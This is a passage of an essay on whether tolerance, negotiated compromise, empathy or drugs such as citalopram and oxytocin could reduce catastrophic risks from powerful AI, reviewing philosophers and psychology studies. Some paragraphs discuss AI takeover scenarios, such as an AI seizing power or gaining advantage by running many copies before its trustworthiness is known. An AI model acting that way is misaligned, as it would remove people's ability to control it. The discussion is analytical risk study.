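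Some critics think spreading one's values is uncooperative, given how much people disagree. Anthis replies that he never hears anyone say "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" He thinks a small circle is a casual attitude that most people would happily give up, though he expects more resistance over insects and simple computer programs. He is probably right that few people value a small circle for its own sake, but many value what it allows them, such as cheap meat, and may defend that quite strongly.

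Nationalists, missionaries and every other movement that expects AI to lock in values forever would have as much reason as Anthis to campaign now. Much of the money would go to countering rival campaigns. Some movements might decide that a final contest over the future justifies going further than campaigning.

### Less rivalry while powerful AI is being built

Tomasik wants teams to compete less fiercely to build AI. He argues that a race puts each team under pressure to build whatever can win, even if it is much worse than the AI the team would ideally want and ignores what the others want. If something restrained the race, the teams would have time to test their systems and negotiate over what AI should be like. They could then expect a better result by their own standards, and so could people like Tomasik, who mainly want AI to cause less suffering.

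He thinks tolerance would help restrain the race. He expects people who know more ways of looking at the world to be more likely to consider everyone their actions affect and less likely to see politics as us against them. He therefore recommends using liberal-arts education, public lectures and philosophy to spread cosmopolitan thinking, by which he means concern for people of every country and outlook. He combines this with "differential intellectual progress", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's term for putting progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it.

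To show why the order might matter, Tomasik imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts this could have made up for the centuries of experience people have had since. He concludes, "We need a more peaceful, democratic, and enlightened world before we play with fire". He applies this prerequisite claim to society as a whole, including its institutions, as well as to people's characters.

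His own doubts weaken the claim considerably. Education speeds up technology as well as wisdom, and economic growth seems to make people more tolerant and democratic but also pays for weapons. He admits that much of his advice sounds like a graduation speech, while competition and power politics drive most of what happens. He guesses that working directly on AI does more good per dollar than encouraging reflection in general, though he doubts the difference is vast.

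The argument is weakest in requiring the change to be widespread. If thoughtful people slow down and reckless ones do not, the reckless are more likely to win, so Tomasik wants a change that influences "all parties in all countries". If the United States slowed its technology and China did not, he thinks the result could be slightly worse for animals and for democracy, but that a slower pace worldwide would matter far more, because most civilian technology crosses borders. For AI that gives its owner a military advantage, he thinks other countries would feel less pressure if the United States slowed down, because it tends to set the pace in military technology. That may have been reasonable in 2013, but a rival close behind might equally take the chance to overtake.

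Another difficulty is that a liberal-arts education takes years to give to one student and decades to spread through a government. If powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei thinks it might, a general increase in tolerance would come too late to shape the first such systems, even if it did good later. A treaty between a few governments could come much sooner, and it would not require the signatories to like each other.

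### A bargain between groups that want different things

Tomasik imagines two Stone Age tribes. One finds the Earth beautiful in its natural state, and the other wants to develop it for human use. They might fight, and the losers would see everything they value destroyed. Or they might agree on modest development with safeguards for nature.

An invented example can illustrate how much such an agreement could be worth. Suppose the tribes share a valley that is half forest and half plain. The preservers value keeping the forest wild at 80 points and keeping the plain wild at 20. The developers value farming the plain at 80 points and cutting timber in the forest at 20. The tribes are equally strong, so if they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning the whole valley, worth 100 points. Each also loses 20 points in deaths and burnt homes, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 −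 20 = 30 points to each tribe.

| What the tribes do | Preservers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for the whole valley | 30 | 30 |
| Give each tribe half the forest and half the plain | 50 | 50 |
| Give the preservers the forest and the developers the plain | 80 | 80 |

Neither tribe's score includes any concern for the other. Each could find the other's way of life disgusting and still prefer the 80 points from agreement to the 30 from war. The best deal is available because they want different things, whereas two tribes of farmers would both have wanted the plain. The tribes also don't have to be equally strong. If the developers had a 90% chance of winning, a war would be worth 70 points to them, still less than the 80 from agreement.

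Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives trade and compromise a large role in the future of AI. The research organisation assumes that only a narrow range of possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one, and doubts that people's values will converge on it unaided. It thinks the most likely way to reach one of these futures is for people who agree only partly about ethics, or who care only partly about doing good, to make deals with each other, though this would work only under the right conditions.

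Trade could reduce the number of people who need to become more empathetic. Suppose that mining asteroids with software that cannot suffer costs 1% more than using software that can, that mining makes up 1% of the economy, and that the people who care about digital minds earn a tenth of all income. They could cover the whole extra cost with 0.1% of their income, and nobody else would have to care about digital minds.

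### Where the bargain fails

The tribes' agreement is worth little if one of them will later do better by breaking it. Suppose farming makes the developers rich, so that after ten years they would have a 95% chance of winning a war and would lose only 5 points in fighting it. War would then be worth 90 points to them, more than the 80 they get from peace. The preservers can foresee this. A war today is worth 30 points to them, while a war in ten years is worth −15, because they would have only a 5% chance of winning and would still lose 20 points in fighting it. Unless they value the peaceful years in between very highly, they will attack now, although both tribes would be better off with a peace they could rely on.

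A neighbouring kingdom could prevent this by promising to punish whichever tribe breaks the agreement. If the punishment took 15 points from the developers, war would be worth 75 to them and they would keep the peace. Companies or countries racing to build AI face a worse version of this problem, because a new system might change their relative strength within months. They would need a way to check on each other and punish cheating. Tolerance cannot replace these measures, but rivals who hate each other may never agree to them.

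Threats can ruin a bargain even when everyone keeps their word. The developers might threaten to burn the forest unless the preservers give up half of it. The preservers may agree, since they would rather keep 40 points than lose all 80. The developers would gain only 10 points, so the two tribes' combined score would fall from 160 to 130. Anthis worries about an extreme case, in which someone threatens to create beings and torture them because a rival cares about them. He thinks threats may be more common than promises, since destroying things is easier than making them. Wider compassion makes people easier to blackmail in this way, because there are more beings they want to protect. It would help more if the people making the threats became compassionate.

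Some values rule out compromise. Suppose the preservers believe that a single ploughed field defiles the entire valley, so the valley is worth nothing to them unless all of it is untouched. Every division then gives them 0 points and fighting gives them 30, so they would not want any agreement, even a reliable one. The same is true of a government that considers its duty unfulfilled while anyone anywhere practises another religion, and of a movement that wants AI to enforce one way of life on everybody.

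Cases like these require acceptance of difference. If the preservers judged their own success by what happens in their own forest, the deal worth 80 points to each tribe would be available again. They would not have to like farming or feel anything for the farmers. This is a smaller change than universal compassion, but it may not be easier, because the people who most need to make it usually think tolerance is wrong.

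Even a perfect agreement between groups of people may do nothing for animals. Forethought notes that many groups won better treatment by protesting and striking, which chickens cannot do. Future developers might also design digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it. Beings that cannot bargain get protection only if someone who can bargain cares about them, so at least some of the people bargaining still need a wider moral circle.

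### How far tolerance should extend to AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that many people who fear AI are being intolerant. They hear that AI systems may become very capable and very unlike humans, and they react as people have often reacted to foreigners, with fear and a wish to control them. Hanson prefers to think of AIs as humanity's descendants. He argues that human descendants would also come to hold values that people alive today would dislike, and that most people do not think this entitles them to control how their distant descendants think.

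The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers him in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024). He takes the charge seriously, because the wish to control everything unlike oneself has a bad history. But in most accounts of catastrophe, the AIs kill people and seize power as well as holding strange values, and a tolerant person may object to those acts no matter who commits them.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith uses the nickname Clippy for an imagined AI that wants only paperclips and destroys everyone to make more of them. Clippy is frightening in large part because it has no respect for anyone else's life or property, and Carlsmith wants humans not to treat beings with different values the same way. Liberal societies already let people pursue odd aims on their own land and with their own money, and an AI that made paperclips within similar limits might be a good neighbour.

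Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) makes the case for tolerance harder to dismiss as softness towards machines, because it extends a worry about AI to humans. If an AI with slightly different values would remake the universe into something worthless by human standards, then a person with enough power might do the same by the standards of someone whose values differ slightly. Anyone who concludes that beings with the wrong values must never have any power will have trouble explaining why that applies only to AI.

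Tolerating an AI's values does not require trusting it with unlimited power, just as a town can let a man worship whatever he likes without giving him the only key to the armoury. The tribes could live with each other's values from the beginning, and their peace was in danger only once the developers expected to win a war with few losses. An AI might gain that kind of advantage much faster than a tribe of farmers, since its makers could run a million copies of it before anyone knew whether it kept its promises.

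Hanson doubts that any single AI will suddenly outgrow everyone else. If he is right, courts and competing AIs would have time to enforce agreements, and people could be relaxed about machines with peculiar tastes. Otherwise, humans would be in the preservers' position and would need guarantees before the balance of power shifted.

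## Whether more empathy makes people act better

Most proposals for moral enhancement assume that people have too little empathy. Satyarthi, for instance, hopes that engineers who recognise a child miner's suffering as their own will build better systems. But some psychologists and philosophers think that feeling others' pain often makes people behave worse. If they are right, a programme that increased empathy could make wide access to dangerous technology less safe.

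### The case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom is the best-known critic of empathy. In his essay *Against Empathy* (2014), whose title he reused for a book, he uses "empathy" to mean emotional empathy. He does not object to kindness, and according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*, he recommends compassion instead.

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that falls on someone nearby, familiar and suffering now, and leaves everyone else in the dark. People also find it harder to empathise with someone whose skin is a different colour or whose appearance repels them. Since nobody can feel the pain of more than one or two people at once, a thousand victims may move us no more than one. In *The Trouble with Empathy*, an interview in Guernica, Bloom blames empathy for people caring more about a little girl stuck in a well than about climate change. *Against Empathy*,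 a review of his book in The American Scholar, notes that strangers sent millions of dollars' worth of gifts to the survivors of the Sandy Hook school shooting.

He also thinks empathy can lead to violence. Someone who feels a victim's pain may want to hurt whoever caused it, so the story of one person's suffering can win support for a war that kills far more people.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further in *Against Empathy* (2011), where he denies that moral judgement depends on empathy and bases it on emotions such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration. He wants people to condemn types of action, such as stealing or torture, without thinking about the particular victim, because an appealing victim could bias them.

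In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) reply that parents can teach children to be outraged by almost anything, including working on Sundays or gay sex between consenting adults. To explain why those acts are not wrong, we have to point out that they harm nobody, which requires thinking about victims. Anger is also no use when suffering is nobody's fault, as after an earthquake. Prinz adds that empathy is not very motivating, but this is hard to reconcile with his complaint that it makes people favour some victims over others, since empathy could hardly do so much damage if it did not move people to act.

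### A child on a waiting list

Some of the best evidence for Bloom's complaint comes from C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist who spent decades arguing that empathy makes people help one another. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) reports two experiments in which participants made decisions that affected other people's welfare. In one, the researchers led some participants to feel empathy for Sheri Summers, a girl waiting for help. They then let participants move her into a group that would get help immediately. Prinz writes that those who empathised overwhelmingly chose to move her, at the expense of others in greater need.

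These participants were trying to be kind, but their kindness harmed someone else. A health minister who has just visited one hospital during an epidemic might make the same mistake and send it vaccines that another hospital needs more.

The experiment is also evidence that empathy moves people to act. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson says that 35 years of laboratory experiments have given quite strong support to his "empathy-altruism hypothesis", which holds that empathic concern makes people want to help someone in need for that person's own sake. By empathic concern he means feelings for that person such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. The usual rival explanation is that helpers only want to end their own discomfort, in which case they would be just as happy to walk away and stop looking.

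Not all psychologists accept Batson's conclusion. *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* reanalysed existing data and added new data. It argues that people make real sacrifices for another person because they see that person as partly themselves, and that empathy alone produces superficial help at best. For public safety, whether a helper will make a large sacrifice for a stranger matters much more than whether her deepest motive is selfish. If the paper is right, more empathy would not lead her to make that sacrifice.

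### Feeling for one's own side

When two groups are hostile, it matters how much more empathy a person feels for one than for the other. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. According to Pacific Standard's *The Many Sides of Empathy*, the researchers measured empathy by how good or bad participants felt about each group's fortunes and misfortunes. "Passive harm" meant, for example, refusing aid that could prevent a terrorist attack on the other group.

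In all three settings, people who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to let it come to harm. People who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the other group and more willing to let it come to harm. Both patterns held after the researchers controlled for each participant's general empathic concern.

Raising people's empathy for every group could still make them less willing to help outsiders, as an invented example shows. Suppose a woman's empathy scores 6 out of 10 for her compatriots and 4 for refugees. Her willingness to help refugees rises by one point for each extra point of empathy for them and falls by one point for each extra point of empathy for compatriots. A course raises her scores to 9 and 5. She now feels more empathy for both groups, but she is two points less willing to help refugees. Bruneau and colleagues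 found effects in these opposite directions, though their equal size here is an assumption.

Evidence from American party politics is similar but more mixed. *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* (Simas, Clifford and Kirkland, 2020) first draws on a national survey of 1,000 people from May 2016. The survey measured empathic concern with seven questions, such as whether respondents feel protective towards someone whom others are taking advantage of. Other things being equal, people with the highest possible score were about 27 percentage points more likely than those with the lowest to give the opposing party the worst available rating. But they were also about 32 points more likely to say they would not mind at all if a relative married a supporter of that party or a neighbour put up its campaign sign.

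Simas and colleagues then gave 1,232 students in Houston an article about a campus protest. In the article, students from one party got a speech cancelled because the speaker was known for insulting their party, and a protester struck a bystander who wanted to hear it. The researchers randomly varied which party the speaker had insulted. Students with little empathic concern were about equally willing to silence either speaker. Among students one standard deviation above average in empathic concern, the wish to silence the speaker rose from 3.22 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale when the speaker had insulted their own party. They were also more likely to find the bystander's injury at least slightly funny when the bystander had come to hear that speaker (68%, up from 54%).

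The second result sounds worse than it is, because more empathic students were less amused by the injury in both versions of the story. The statistical model implies only that empathic concern reduced amusement less than half as much when the bystander had come to hear the other side. More empathic students also felt more sympathy for the bystander and wanted milder punishment for the protesters, whichever party was involved. Empathy did not make these students cruel, although it did make them less supportive of free speech for opponents.

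A Dutch team repeated both studies in a country with 19 parties in parliament. Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024), in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, surveyed 1,258 voters and again found that people with more empathic concern were more hostile to the parties they opposed. Their experiment with 438 students did not reproduce the censorship result, as students with more empathic concern were not significantly more biased against the opposing speaker. The team had planned for 900 participants and had too few to test the result about amusement.

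Perspective-taking showed the opposite pattern. Dutch voters who were better at it were less polarised, and the students who scored highest on it showed no bias in whom they wanted to silence. Gillissen and colleagues suggest training perspective-taking while leaving empathic concern alone, though they admit this would be difficult because people high in one tend to be high in the other. But Simas and colleagues, who found little benefit from perspective-taking in America, cite research in which people who were good at it behaved more selfishly in competitive games. The same skill might therefore help one AI company outwit another.

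These studies are as much a problem for the compassion Bloom recommends as for the empathy he attacks, because the questionnaires measured sympathy and protectiveness, which are close to compassion. Persson and Savulescu had already argued that compassion is no fairer than empathy. People feel more compassion for friends than for strangers, and more for one named child than for a crowd.

The surveys measured how empathic people already were, so they don't establish that raising someone's empathy would make that person more hostile. Results are more encouraging when researchers choose whom participants empathize with. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997), in *Empathy and Attitudes*, found that inducing empathy for a young woman with AIDS, or for a homeless man, improved participants' attitudes toward people with AIDS or homeless people in general. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015), in *Minding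 the Gap*, assigned people to newly invented competing groups and found that they felt more empathy for members of their own group. Short descriptions of individuals narrowed the difference, especially when they covered what those individuals were thinking and feeling.

Simas and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the contrast. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides whom participants will think about, whereas in daily life people mostly spend time with others like themselves and so empathize with their own side.

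### Can people choose whom to feel for?

The psychologist Jamil Zaki thinks people have more choice about empathy than Bloom allows. *Empathy at the Gates* (2022) sets out his view that people approach or avoid empathy depending on what they expect to gain or lose from it. They avoid it when it seems like hard work or when helping would be expensive, and they make more effort for relatives. If he is right, bias is not built into empathy, and different incentives could make people's empathy less biased. For example, a nurse might make the effort to imagine how a rude patient feels if her colleagues valued it.

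But incentives can also discourage empathy. A general planning an invasion has a strong incentive not to imagine life in the city he is about to shell. If Zaki is right, he can avoid imagining it even if he is no colder than most people.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that people can choose to empathize, because they define empathy as vividly imagining what someone feels, without feeling it, and people can imagine things on purpose. A smoker hardly thinks about the lung cancer he may have in thirty years. But he can reason that the pain will be just as real when it comes and make himself picture it, which gives him more motivation to stop. He could also make himself imagine the feelings of a stranger whose dirty clothes had put him off. For a famine, he could imagine one victim's suffering in detail and then remind himself that every other victim's is equally real.

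They call this reflective empathy and do not claim it removes the bias completely. The smoker will still care more about today's craving. But they think someone who tried to do without empathy might end up caring about nobody, including himself in old age. They say Bloom may be right that people design fair policies best without empathy, but that people may still need it to carry those policies out.

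Bloom is closer to this position than his title suggests. If he could design a child's genes, he would keep the child's empathy but make sure reason could shape and override it. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) also reject a choice between reason and empathy in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. They compared ordinary people with people who had donated an organ to a stranger and with effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with the money and time they give.

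Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument when it comes to people who already want to be fair. Their method requires effort to imagine a stranger's pain, and nobody makes that effort without some concern to begin with. It also depends on what a person concludes when he reasons. A militant who believes that his people's enemies deserve to suffer could reflect for hours and only picture his own people's wounds more vividly.

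Too much empathy can also wear people out. Persson and Savulescu accept that a doctor who keeps imagining her patients' pain may become too upset to treat them. They approvingly quote a Buddhist scholar who says meditation can help people move quickly from sharing distress to acting with compassion.

### Which quality would reduce which danger

Besides empathy, the main qualities that a programme of moral improvement could aim to strengthen are compassion, a sense of justice, impartiality (giving the same interests equal weight, whoever has them) and self-control. Whether any of them is worth strengthening depends on whether the danger comes from the rare attacker who wants to kill on a large scale, the careless majority who contribute to harms such as climate change, or an ambitious leader who might use powerful AI to seize control.

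| Quality | Rare attacker | Careless majority | Ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Helps only if he feels it for his victims | Helps if it reaches distant people | May favour whoever is in front of him |
| Sense of justice | May restrain him or drive him on | Helps people accept a fair share of the cost | Helps if he thinks the rules bind him too |
| Impartiality | Weakens revenge for a group, but not hatred of everyone | Helps most | Weakens favouritism, but not overconfidence |
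| Self-control | Stops the impulsive, helps the patient | Helps people keep resolutions | May make him more effective |

Impartiality looks most useful for the careless majority, because they never meet most of the people they harm. Self-control helps someone who has decided to fly less but keeps giving in. Even perfect self-control wouldn't make a selfish man fly less, because his flights hardly affect his own future. Impartiality also needs some feeling behind it, since a person may agree that a stranger's life matters as much as her sister's and still do nothing.

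The case for a sense of justice is less clear. Persson and Savulescu trace it to a tit-for-tat strategy that humans share with many animals, rewarding those who benefit us or those close to us and punishing those who harm us or them. People can then consider whether their anger is justified, for example whether the harm was an accident. Altruism and a sense of justice are the two core moral dispositions in their theory, and they think justice needs more correction from reason. Philosophers still disagree about what is just, and a man bent on revenge may have a very strong sense of justice. A sense of justice could restrain a leader who believed the law applied to him, but many rulers have thought justice required them to stay in power.

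Self-control could be the most dangerous quality to strengthen in everyone. Amodei suggested that most disturbed loners may lack the patience for a biological attack. Better self-control would prevent some impulsive shootings, but it might also give some of these loners the patience they lack. An ambitious leader who could control his temper would also make fewer mistakes on his way to power.

In *Moral neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu suggest that capacities such as empathy are less promising targets for enhancement than second-order capacities, which let a person adjust such responses to the situation. A judge could feel less for the defendant in court and more for her daughter at home. This would avoid many of the problems in Bloom's examples, but the person would still choose how to adjust her responses. The review *Sympathy-Empathy and the Radicalization of Young People*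 (2022) warns that even deeply sympathetic people can sometimes mute their sympathy for someone they see as an enemy. An extremist with better control over his feelings might use it to do the same.

### Why more empathy may not stop the attacker

Some potential attackers care about almost nobody. Bloom accepts that psychopaths tend to have little empathy but says there is no evidence that this causes their bad behaviour. Persson and Savulescu answer that psychopaths also care little about their own future, so neither pity nor fear of prison restrains them when they are angry or want something. If Persson and Savulescu are right, giving psychopaths empathy might help a great deal. But average empathy in the population could rise without psychopaths changing, either because they never take part in the programme or because they have no empathy for it to build on. An attacker with a delusion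 that he is saving the world might not change either, however much he cares about people.

Others kill because they are loyal to a group they believe to be wronged. The British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* describes terrorists as one product of moral beliefs that encourage care for some people and allow aggression towards others. The review of radicalisation mentions young people whose identity has fused with their group's and who are willing to fight and die for it. Such a person may already feel his own people's suffering intensely. Videos of bombed children could make him feel it more, which would give him more reason to attack unless his concern for the other side grew too.

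Persson and Savulescu deny that empathy starts this kind of aggression. They think the tit-for-tat instinct makes people angry with whoever hurt those they care about, and empathy with the victims only amplifies the anger. They add that empathy can also restrain people if they direct it at the offender. But amplified anger is still a threat to public safety, and empathy can restrain a militant only if he is willing to imagine his enemy's life.

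The earlier example, in which a hundred potential attackers among a million users create a 63% yearly chance of catastrophe, shows how much this might matter. Suppose that sixty of the hundred care about nobody and forty want revenge for their group, and that a programme makes everyone else much more empathic but has no effect on the sixty. The table gives the result for different effects on the forty.

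| Effect on the forty who want revenge | Each one's yearly chance of misuse | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% |
| They feel more for their own group only | 1.5% | 70% |
| They come to feel for their enemies as well | 0.5% | 55% |
| They give up revenge entirely | 0% | 45% |

These numbers are invented, and no study described here measured actual violence. Bruneau and colleagues measured attitudes and willingness to help, and Simas and colleagues measured the opinions of voters and students. There is hopeful evidence too. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members is attenuated by trait empathy* (2022) found that hostility to foreigners reduced compassion for them less in people with more empathy.

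A programme that measured its success by average empathy could report the same improvement in all four rows. To tell the rows apart, its organisers would have to measure what people feel for the group they like least. This matters especially for a drug such as oxytocin, a hormone that may strengthen loyalty to one's own group. Even in the best row, the chance of catastrophe is still 45% every year, because the sixty people who care about nobody have not changed.

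## Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection

Supporters of moral bioenhancement hope that biological interventions could achieve some of the effects of teaching and reflection more quickly. If people's reluctance to harm others depends partly on a chemical in the brain, a tablet that raised its level might strengthen that reluctance within hours. The idea has some plausibility because alcohol can make a gentle person violent in one evening, although it is harder to make someone gentler than they were before. Researchers have mostly looked for such effects in healthy volunteers making small decisions in laboratories.

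### Serotonin and the reluctance to harm

Nerve cells release serotonin to signal to each other, then reabsorb it. Citalopram, a common antidepressant, slows this reabsorption, so more serotonin stays active between the cells. Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, used citalopram to raise serotonin in healthy volunteers and tested their judgement and behaviour.

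The judgement test used imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to kill one innocent person to save several others. The behaviour test was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the second accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Citalopram made volunteers more averse to personally harming someone and less likely to reject unfair offers.

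Crockett and colleagues attribute both results to the same motive, because rejecting an offer costs the other player money. But players also punish unfairness by rejecting low offers. In Persson and Savulescu's terms, citalopram may have strengthened altruism at the expense of the sense of justice.

Harris and his fellow bioethicist Sarah Chan doubt that making people more reluctant to cause harm would be an improvement. They ask whether Jasper Schuringa would have overpowered the bomber on his flight if he had been averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation*, a defence of research on enhancement, answers that the dilemmas involve harm to innocent people and often have no agreed solution, whereas almost everyone thinks Schuringa was right. The other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop the bomber. This reply is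 convincing about Schuringa, but it also shows that the dilemmas reveal little about emergencies.

Citalopram may not act on anything specifically moral. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, people normally hold back or slow down when they expect something bad to happen, and a modest fall in brain serotonin abolishes this response. Rats with very little serotonin become insensitive to punishment. Citalopram might therefore make people more cautious about bad outcomes in general, including hurting somebody. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues had earlier found that most people are more reluctant to inflict pain on others than on themselves. Their 2015 paper, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, found that serotonin and dopamine affect such choices differently.

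The most discouraging result from 2010 for public safety is that citalopram had stronger effects on volunteers who were already high in empathy. Such a drug would do least for the people who most need to change. Tens of millions of people already take antidepressants of this type, and someone would probably have noticed a large improvement in their conduct by now. However, they differ from other people in too many ways for a simple comparison to settle the question.

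### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. In other mammals it also helps form bonds between mates and between mothers and young, apparently by reducing the urge to avoid others. Researchers give it to people as a nasal spray.

The experiment that made it famous used a trust game. Two strangers, an investor and a trustee, each start with 12 units of money. The investor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units to the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount. The trustee can then return any amount or nothing. If the investor sends all 12 units, the trustee has 48 and the investor has none unless the trustee returns some.

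In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) gave male students in Zurich either oxytocin or a placebo 50 minutes before they played a trust game. Of the 29 investors who took oxytocin, 13 showed the maximum level of trust, compared with 6 of the 29 who took the placebo. The oxytocin group sent trustees an average of 9.6 units and the placebo group 8.1, an effect size of about 0.5. Oxytocin made no difference when a random mechanism instead of a trustee decided the return, so it had not simply made the students more willing to take risks.

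The extra 1.5 units were worth 0.60 Swiss francs per decision. The evidence was also weaker than the title suggests. Kosfeld and colleagues calculated a 2.9% probability that chance alone would produce an increase this large. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double that figure, to just above the usual 5% limit.

Trustees who took oxytocin returned no more money than trustees who took the placebo. This result matters more for catastrophic risk than the one about investors, because the danger comes from people who would abuse power rather than people who are slow to entrust it to others. Investors who sent 12 units also earned slightly less on average than those who sent 4 or 8. Kosfeld and colleagues warned that selfish people could use oxytocin to win people's trust and then exploit it.

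Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a review, notes that researchers had counted six failed replications by 2015. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) reported two failed attempts to repeat their own laboratory's earlier result. In the earlier experiment, participants put confidential information about themselves in an envelope, and those given oxytocin were much more willing to leave it open. The new experiments ruled out a large effect but not a small one.

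*Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test, which studied 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. The team included Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, and published its hypothesis in advance. Some of the men sat together in groups of eight before the game, much as the Zurich students had done, and the others never met. The team expected oxytocin to work best among the men who had met, but found no effect in that group. Among the men who never met, oxytocin seemed to increase trust in those who had scored low on a questionnaire about trusting people. The researchers treated this result only as a hint because they had not predicted it.

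In August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported a test of the earlier hint that oxytocin makes less trusting people more trusting. For *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, they recruited 359 men who scored low on trust and had them play a trust game anonymously. Men who took oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money than those who took the placebo, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. When the team added comparable men from the earlier experiment, bringing the total to 578, the difference was almost 17%. Nobody yet knows why oxytocin has this effect or whether it has the same effect in women.

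In another large replication, *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll, Schruers and colleagues tested 211 people and pooled their results with those of 321 from the 2020 experiment. They found no increase in trust, and no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. The setting may explain why this differs from the 2020 experiment, where the hint of an effect appeared only among men who had never met. If so, a few minutes together at a table is enough to remove the effect, and few real situations are as anonymous as the game.

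Even a reliable effect on distrustful men would have mixed value. It might help two governments reach an agreement that both mean to keep, but it would harm a government whose suspicions were correct. Oxytocin's effects on generosity also seem to vary from person to person. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a study in which oxytocin increased donations by adults who had suffered more adversity as children.

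### Loyalty to one's own group

Some of the more worrying experiments concern whom oxytocin makes people care about. In three experiments reported in *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans* (2010), the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues divided men into competing groups and gave them oxytocin or a placebo. The men then made decisions that affected how much money they, their group and the other group received. Oxytocin increased trust and cooperation within the group. It also increased defensive aggression towards the other group, though not unprovoked attacks.

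De Dreu's team then used real nationalities in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011). In one experiment described by National Geographic, 66 white Dutch men judged how strongly people in photographs would feel various emotions. They attributed emotions seen as uniquely human, such as hope and embarrassment, more to Dutch people than to Middle Eastern people, and oxytocin widened the gap. Other experiments asked participants whether they would sacrifice one person, from either their own group or another, to save a larger number. Across the experiments, oxytocin mainly increased the men's favouritism towards their own group and, to a lesser extent, their hostility towards outsiders.

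Group loyalty can also make people dishonest. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders*, a review, describes a trial in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own success, knowing that a false report would earn money for their group. The men given oxytocin lied more, and faster. Similar loyalty could lead an engineer at an AI company to hide a failed safety test to protect her colleagues.

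These experiments deserve the same caution as the original finding on trust, because they come from the same period and also gave a single dose to young men. A critic who dismisses the trust result as too small and unreliable can't treat the results on favouritism as established. Oxytocin has not reliably made people more moral, and there is some evidence that it could make groups treat each other worse.

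### MDMA, psychedelics and brain stimulation

MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, makes nerve cells release large amounts of serotonin and also raises oxytocin in the blood. People who take it often feel unusually close to others for several hours. Psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD act mainly by stimulating one type of serotonin receptor. At high doses they can make people feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has disappeared, and some later describe this as one of the most important experiences of their lives.

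Researchers typically study moral effects by asking people how connected or empathetic they feel, or by having them recognise emotions in photographs and share small sums of money. Such trials are hard to keep blind. Most people can tell whether they have taken LSD, so someone who expects it to make her more loving may report that it did. Her friends' opinion six months later would be better evidence, especially if they did not know which treatment she had received.

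A feeling of unity does not determine how a person will act. Aum Shinrikyo gave followers LSD during initiation rituals. The drug did not cause the cult's nerve-gas attack, but followers took it among people who revered a murderous teacher, and it did not turn them against him. Someone who takes the same drug with a careful therapist may become kinder, probably largely because of the therapist.

Brain stimulation can be aimed roughly at a particular region. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a current of one or two milliamps, which makes the nerve cells underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses magnetic pulses to make them fire. Experiments on morality often target the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which helps people control impulses and follow rules. Others target a region above and behind the ear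 that is active when people work out what someone else believes.

Researchers again usually measure the effects with dilemmas and games, often within an hour of the stimulation. These tests cannot show how a man will behave when he is drunk and angry a month later. Surgeons can implant electrodes deep in the brain that work for years, as they do for some people with Parkinson's disease, but the operation can cause bleeding and infection, which rules it out for large numbers of healthy people. The choice of target also matters, because stronger self-control could help someone patiently plan an attack.

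### Choosing among embryos

Persson and Savulescu consider genetic selection a possible means of moral enhancement. Parents using in vitro fertilisation would test several embryos and implant the one with the best predicted moral traits. Unlike a drug, this would not change anyone's brain.

A polygenic score forecasts a trait such as agreeableness by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers build the score by comparing the DNA of many adults with their answers to a personality questionnaire. Selection therefore favours embryos whose genes resemble those of adults who describe themselves as agreeable, and describing oneself as agreeable is quite different from behaving morally.

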